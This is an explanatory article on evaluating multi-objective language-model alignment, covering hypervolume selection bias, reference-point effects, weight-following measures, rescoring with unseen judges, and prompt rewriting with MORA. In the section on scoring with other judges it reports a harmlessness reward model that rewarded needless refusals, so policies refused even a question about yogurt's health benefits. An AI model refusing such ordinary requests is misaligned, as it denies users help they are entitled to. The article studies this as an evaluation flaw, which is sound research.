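*Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) proves that solutions that are Pareto optimal on a sample of data can approximate all the truly Pareto-optimal ones, but some of them may be close to a truly optimal solution on only some objectives. For example, a policy that measures 0.81 on helpfulness and 0.20 on harmlessness looks undominated next to one that measures 0.80 and 0.60. But its 0.01 lead on helpfulness could easily be noise, and it is far worse on harmlessness. It adds only 0.002 to the hypervolume, yet it makes the frontier look 0.4 longer on the harmlessness axis.

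### Scoring again on fresh prompts

Fresh prompts remove the selection bias from each policy's scores, because luck on the first set is unrelated to luck on the second. In the example, the selected policies would again average (0.5, 0.5). Their hypervolume would fall from 0.33 to about 0.29 but stay above 0.25, because it still depends on the outer edge of several noisy points. With 1,024 fresh prompts instead of 64, it would fall to about 0.26.

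Dropping policies that turn out to be dominated on the new prompts brings the bias back. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mind the Gap* that a user could have chosen one of the dropped models based on its earlier scores. They propose calculating two hypervolumes from the models selected on the first dataset. The optimistic one uses the models that are still undominated on the test data, and the pessimistic one assumes that the user ends up with the worst of the selected models.

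They tried this on random forests that predict credit risk, with precision and recall as the objectives. After a search through 500 configurations, the hypervolume was 0.656 on the data used for selection. On the test data, it was 0.638 by the optimistic measure and 0.572 by the pessimistic one. After only 200 configurations, the hypervolume had been 0.643 on the selection data and 0.606 by the pessimistic test measure, so the longer search made an unlucky choice worse even though the frontier appeared to improve.

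Feurer and colleagues count one method as better only if its pessimistic hypervolume exceeds the other's optimistic one. By this rule, a random forest beat a linear model after 200 configurations, but neither clearly won after 500, even though the random forest still led on the selection data.

*Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (2023) also argues that an evaluation should count the mistakes users make when they choose based on inaccurate scores. For weighted sums, a developer can do this by picking a policy for each weight vector on the first set of prompts, then reporting that policy's weighted score on the second set. On average, the reported score equals the learned reward a user would receive.

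In a simulator, repeated measurements can reveal the true values. *Handling Noise in Search-Based Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) compares the hypervolume of the original noisy scores with the hypervolume after averaging 30 repetitions of each solution. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) scores methods on its benchmarks using the noiseless objectives themselves. For a language model, more measurements only give a more precise estimate of the average *learned* reward. In the earlier example with the overrated response D, a million fresh prompts would confirm the balanced policy's 0.77 on each objective, although its true reward is 0.14.

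### Moving the reference point

One failed baseline can decide which of the other methods wins. Suppose a wide method produces policies at (1.0, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.0), and a narrow one produces policies at (0.7, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.7). Under Lee and colleagues' rule, which sets the reference point from the worst scores of all the compared methods, adding a failed baseline at (−0.5, −0.5) reverses the ranking of the other two:

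| Methods compared | Reference point | Hypervolume of the wide method | Hypervolume of the narrow method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide and narrow | (0.12, 0.12) | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Wide, narrow and the failed baseline | (−0.65, −0.65) | 2.08 | 1.81 |

Neither method has changed, but the more distant reference point favours the wide one.

Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. Rewards-in-Context has a hypervolume of 6.6 on harmlessness and helpfulness in Lee and colleagues' tests on BeaverTails, but 9.3 in He and colleagues' tests of MOC. So we can't conclude that MAESTRO, with 10.6 in the first paper, is better than MOC, with 10.2 in the second. Differences in reward scale cause the same problem.

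Hypervolume depends on how the objectives are defined, so even figures from the same paper may not be comparable. In Jiang and colleagues' summarization test, SURF had a hypervolume of 4.03 with the KL penalty counted and 4.24 without it, while evenly spaced weights scored 3.76 and 4.00. Comparing SURF's 4.03 with the 4.00 for even weights would make its lead look like 0.03, when it is 0.27 with the penalty counted and 0.24 without it.

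### Whether the model follows the weights

Hypervolume is computed from the reward vectors a model can produce, regardless of which weights produced them. Suppose a conditioned model reaches (helpfulness, harmlessness) rewards of (0.8, 0.3) when a user puts 80% of the weight on helpfulness, and (0.3, 0.8) when a user puts 80% on harmlessness. If a bug swaps the two responses, the hypervolume measured from (0, 0) is still 0.39, but each user's weighted return falls from 0.70 to 0.40.

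Lee and colleagues' *inner product* measure would detect the bug. It averages the weighted returns at the requested weight vectors. Their worst-case return is the lowest of these returns, and their *preference gap* is the highest minus the lowest.

None of these measures is sufficient alone. For example, if the full answer A is at (1, 0), the refusal C is at (0, 1) and there is no KL penalty, a model that ignores the weights and flips a coin between A and C has a return of 0.5 for every user. A model that follows the weights perfectly has a return of 0.5 at equal weights and 1 at either end. Both have a worst-case return of 0.5, and the model that ignores the weights has the better preference gap, at zero. The inner product distinguishes them, averaging 0.50 for the first model and 0.77 for the second over eleven evenly spaced weights.

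A developer who chooses a method only by its average score may pick one that serves some users poorly. In Lee and colleagues' summarization test, Panacea had the highest inner product, 0.67, but the lowest hypervolume and the lowest worst-case return, −0.62. Its return was about 2.5 at the weights it served best, compared with 1.9 for MAESTRO.

### Scoring with other judges

A different judge may expose a reward model's mistakes, which fresh prompts can't do. When Lee and colleagues rescored existing responses with unseen reward models, MAESTRO stayed ahead on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, while the performance of Rewards-in-Context collapsed. They attribute the collapse to its training, which ties the model to the scores of particular reward models.

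On HH-RLHF, the original harmlessness model rewarded needless refusals, which affected every method. At weights that favoured harmlessness, the policies refused even a question about the health benefits of yogurt. Under the new judges, moving further towards harmlessness made the policies worse on *both* objectives, so half of each apparent frontier consisted of bad choices. Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails the cleaner test because its prompts really are harmful, so refusing them is correct.

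In *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) trained policies with reward models based on Qwen3 4B and evaluated them on 1,000 HH-RLHF prompts with separate, larger reward models based on Qwen 32B. They set the same target for KL divergence in every run so that no method could gain an advantage by drifting further from its starting model.

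Their method prepares a model for *best-of-N sampling*, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. It produced a better frontier than ordinary weighted-sum training with N = 4, but not without this extra sampling. A separate judge is especially useful here because choosing the highest reward favours responses whose reward is too high.

A point on such a frontier also may not describe any single response. The training objective uses the helpfulness of the most helpful response and the harmlessness of the most harmless one, which are often different responses. If a policy produces A or C with equal probability, four samples include at least one A with probability 15/16, and likewise for C. The policy therefore scores (0.94, 0.94), although neither response is good on both objectives. This score is meaningful only for users who will choose between the responses.

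A larger judge may correct some of a smaller one's fitting errors, but models from the same family may share other errors. Takakura and colleagues used the larger models because human evaluation can be expensive. Lee and colleagues also relied on reward models for their check, so neither test shows how people would rank the policies along the frontier.

### Whether the prompts limit the frontier

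The choice of prompts affects which trade-offs are possible. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that many safety prompts leave no room for a response that is both safe and helpful. On such prompts, over 30% of their model's responses received the lowest of five helpfulness scores. Generating 64 responses per prompt instead of 16 did not improve the distribution of scores.

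That result alone is weak evidence of a ceiling. If the distribution includes every response, it should stay about the same however many the model generates, because extra samples would improve only the best response. The training results are more informative. Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on a mixture of safety and helpfulness data, using preference pairs chosen from 16, 32 or 64 responses per prompt. The trained model beat the starting model on helpfulness 54%, 53% and 54% of the time, respectively. A model trained on helpfulness data alone won 68% of the time, but only 30% of its responses to harmful requests were harmless.

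Their method, MORA, rewrites the prompts by combining a dangerous request with an unrelated harmless one, so that a good response can refuse the first and answer the second. It generates four versions of each combined prompt and eight responses to each version. It discards versions whose responses are all safe or all unsafe. Of the rest, it keeps the one with the largest reward difference between its best safe response and its worst unsafe one. Those two responses become a training pair.

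When 5,856 such examples replaced the pure safety data, the model was harmless on 96.5% of harmful requests and had a helpfulness win rate of 79.1%. MO-ODPO, one of the strongest baselines, scored 95.0% and 69.1%. The same safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, helped choose MORA's training pairs and scored its harmlessness, so the harmlessness result is not an independent measurement.

The experiment also scored the two qualities on different prompts, harmlessness on AdvBench and helpfulness on AlpacaEval, which can hide a conflict between them. Suppose half of all prompts are dangerous and allow only A at (1, 0) or C at (0, 1), while the other half are ordinary and have an ideal response at (1, 1). Scoring both qualities on every prompt gives a frontier from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 1). If the developer scores harmlessness only on dangerous prompts and helpfulness only on ordinary ones, a single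 policy reaches (1, 1) and the measured frontier shrinks to that point.

MORA's results are therefore good evidence that training on rewritten prompts can make a model refuse dangerous requests without making it less helpful elsewhere, but they don't show that the trade-off on an unchanged dangerous prompt has disappeared.

Before training, a developer can check whether two reward models conflict by measuring how often they agree on which of two responses is better. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the harmlessness and helpfulness models agreed on only 26% of pairs, well below the 50% expected by chance. The summary-quality and faithfulness models agreed on 44%, which fits the small trade-off on the summarization task.

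### A protocol

A developer could combine these checks as follows:

1. **Fix the test in advance.** Choose the weights, reward scales and reference point before seeing any results. Set aside one group of prompts for selecting policies and another for the final scores, and score both objectives on the same prompts.
2. **Repeat the training.** Train every method with several random seeds, giving each method the same number of candidate checkpoints and a similar KL divergence. Select policies using only the first group of prompts.
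3. **Score new responses.** Generate responses to the second group and score them with the training reward models and with at least one unseen judge per objective. Keep every selected policy in the results, even if it is now dominated.
4. **Report more than hypervolume.** Include the largest gap, the inner product and the worst-case return, and publish the average reward vectors so that others can apply a different reference point.
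5. **Calculate intervals.** Resample the seeds and prompts many times, using the same prompts for every method, and recalculate the differences in hypervolume and gaps each time.
6. **Ask people.** Have human raters compare neighbouring policies separately on each objective, without knowing which policy produced which response.

Confidence intervals would make close results easier to interpret. If the ten evaluation batches in Jiang and colleagues' language-model test were independent, the difference in average hypervolume between the two methods would have a standard error of about 0.15, so SURF's lead of 0.27 would be 1.8 standard errors. Comparing the methods batch by batch might give a more precise estimate, but it still wouldn't account for variation between training runs.

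The human comparisons don't need a common reward scale. If the frontier is real, each policy should beat its less helpful neighbour on helpfulness and lose to it on harmlessness. A policy that loses on both is probably dominated by that neighbour. With 400 independent judgements, the 95% margin of error on a win rate is about 5 percentage points. At that sample size, comparing all five neighbouring pairs among six policies on two objectives would take 4,000 judgements, while comparing only the two end policies with a middle one would take 1,600. Raters need enough time to check facts, or they may favour the same confidently stated errors that the reward models do.
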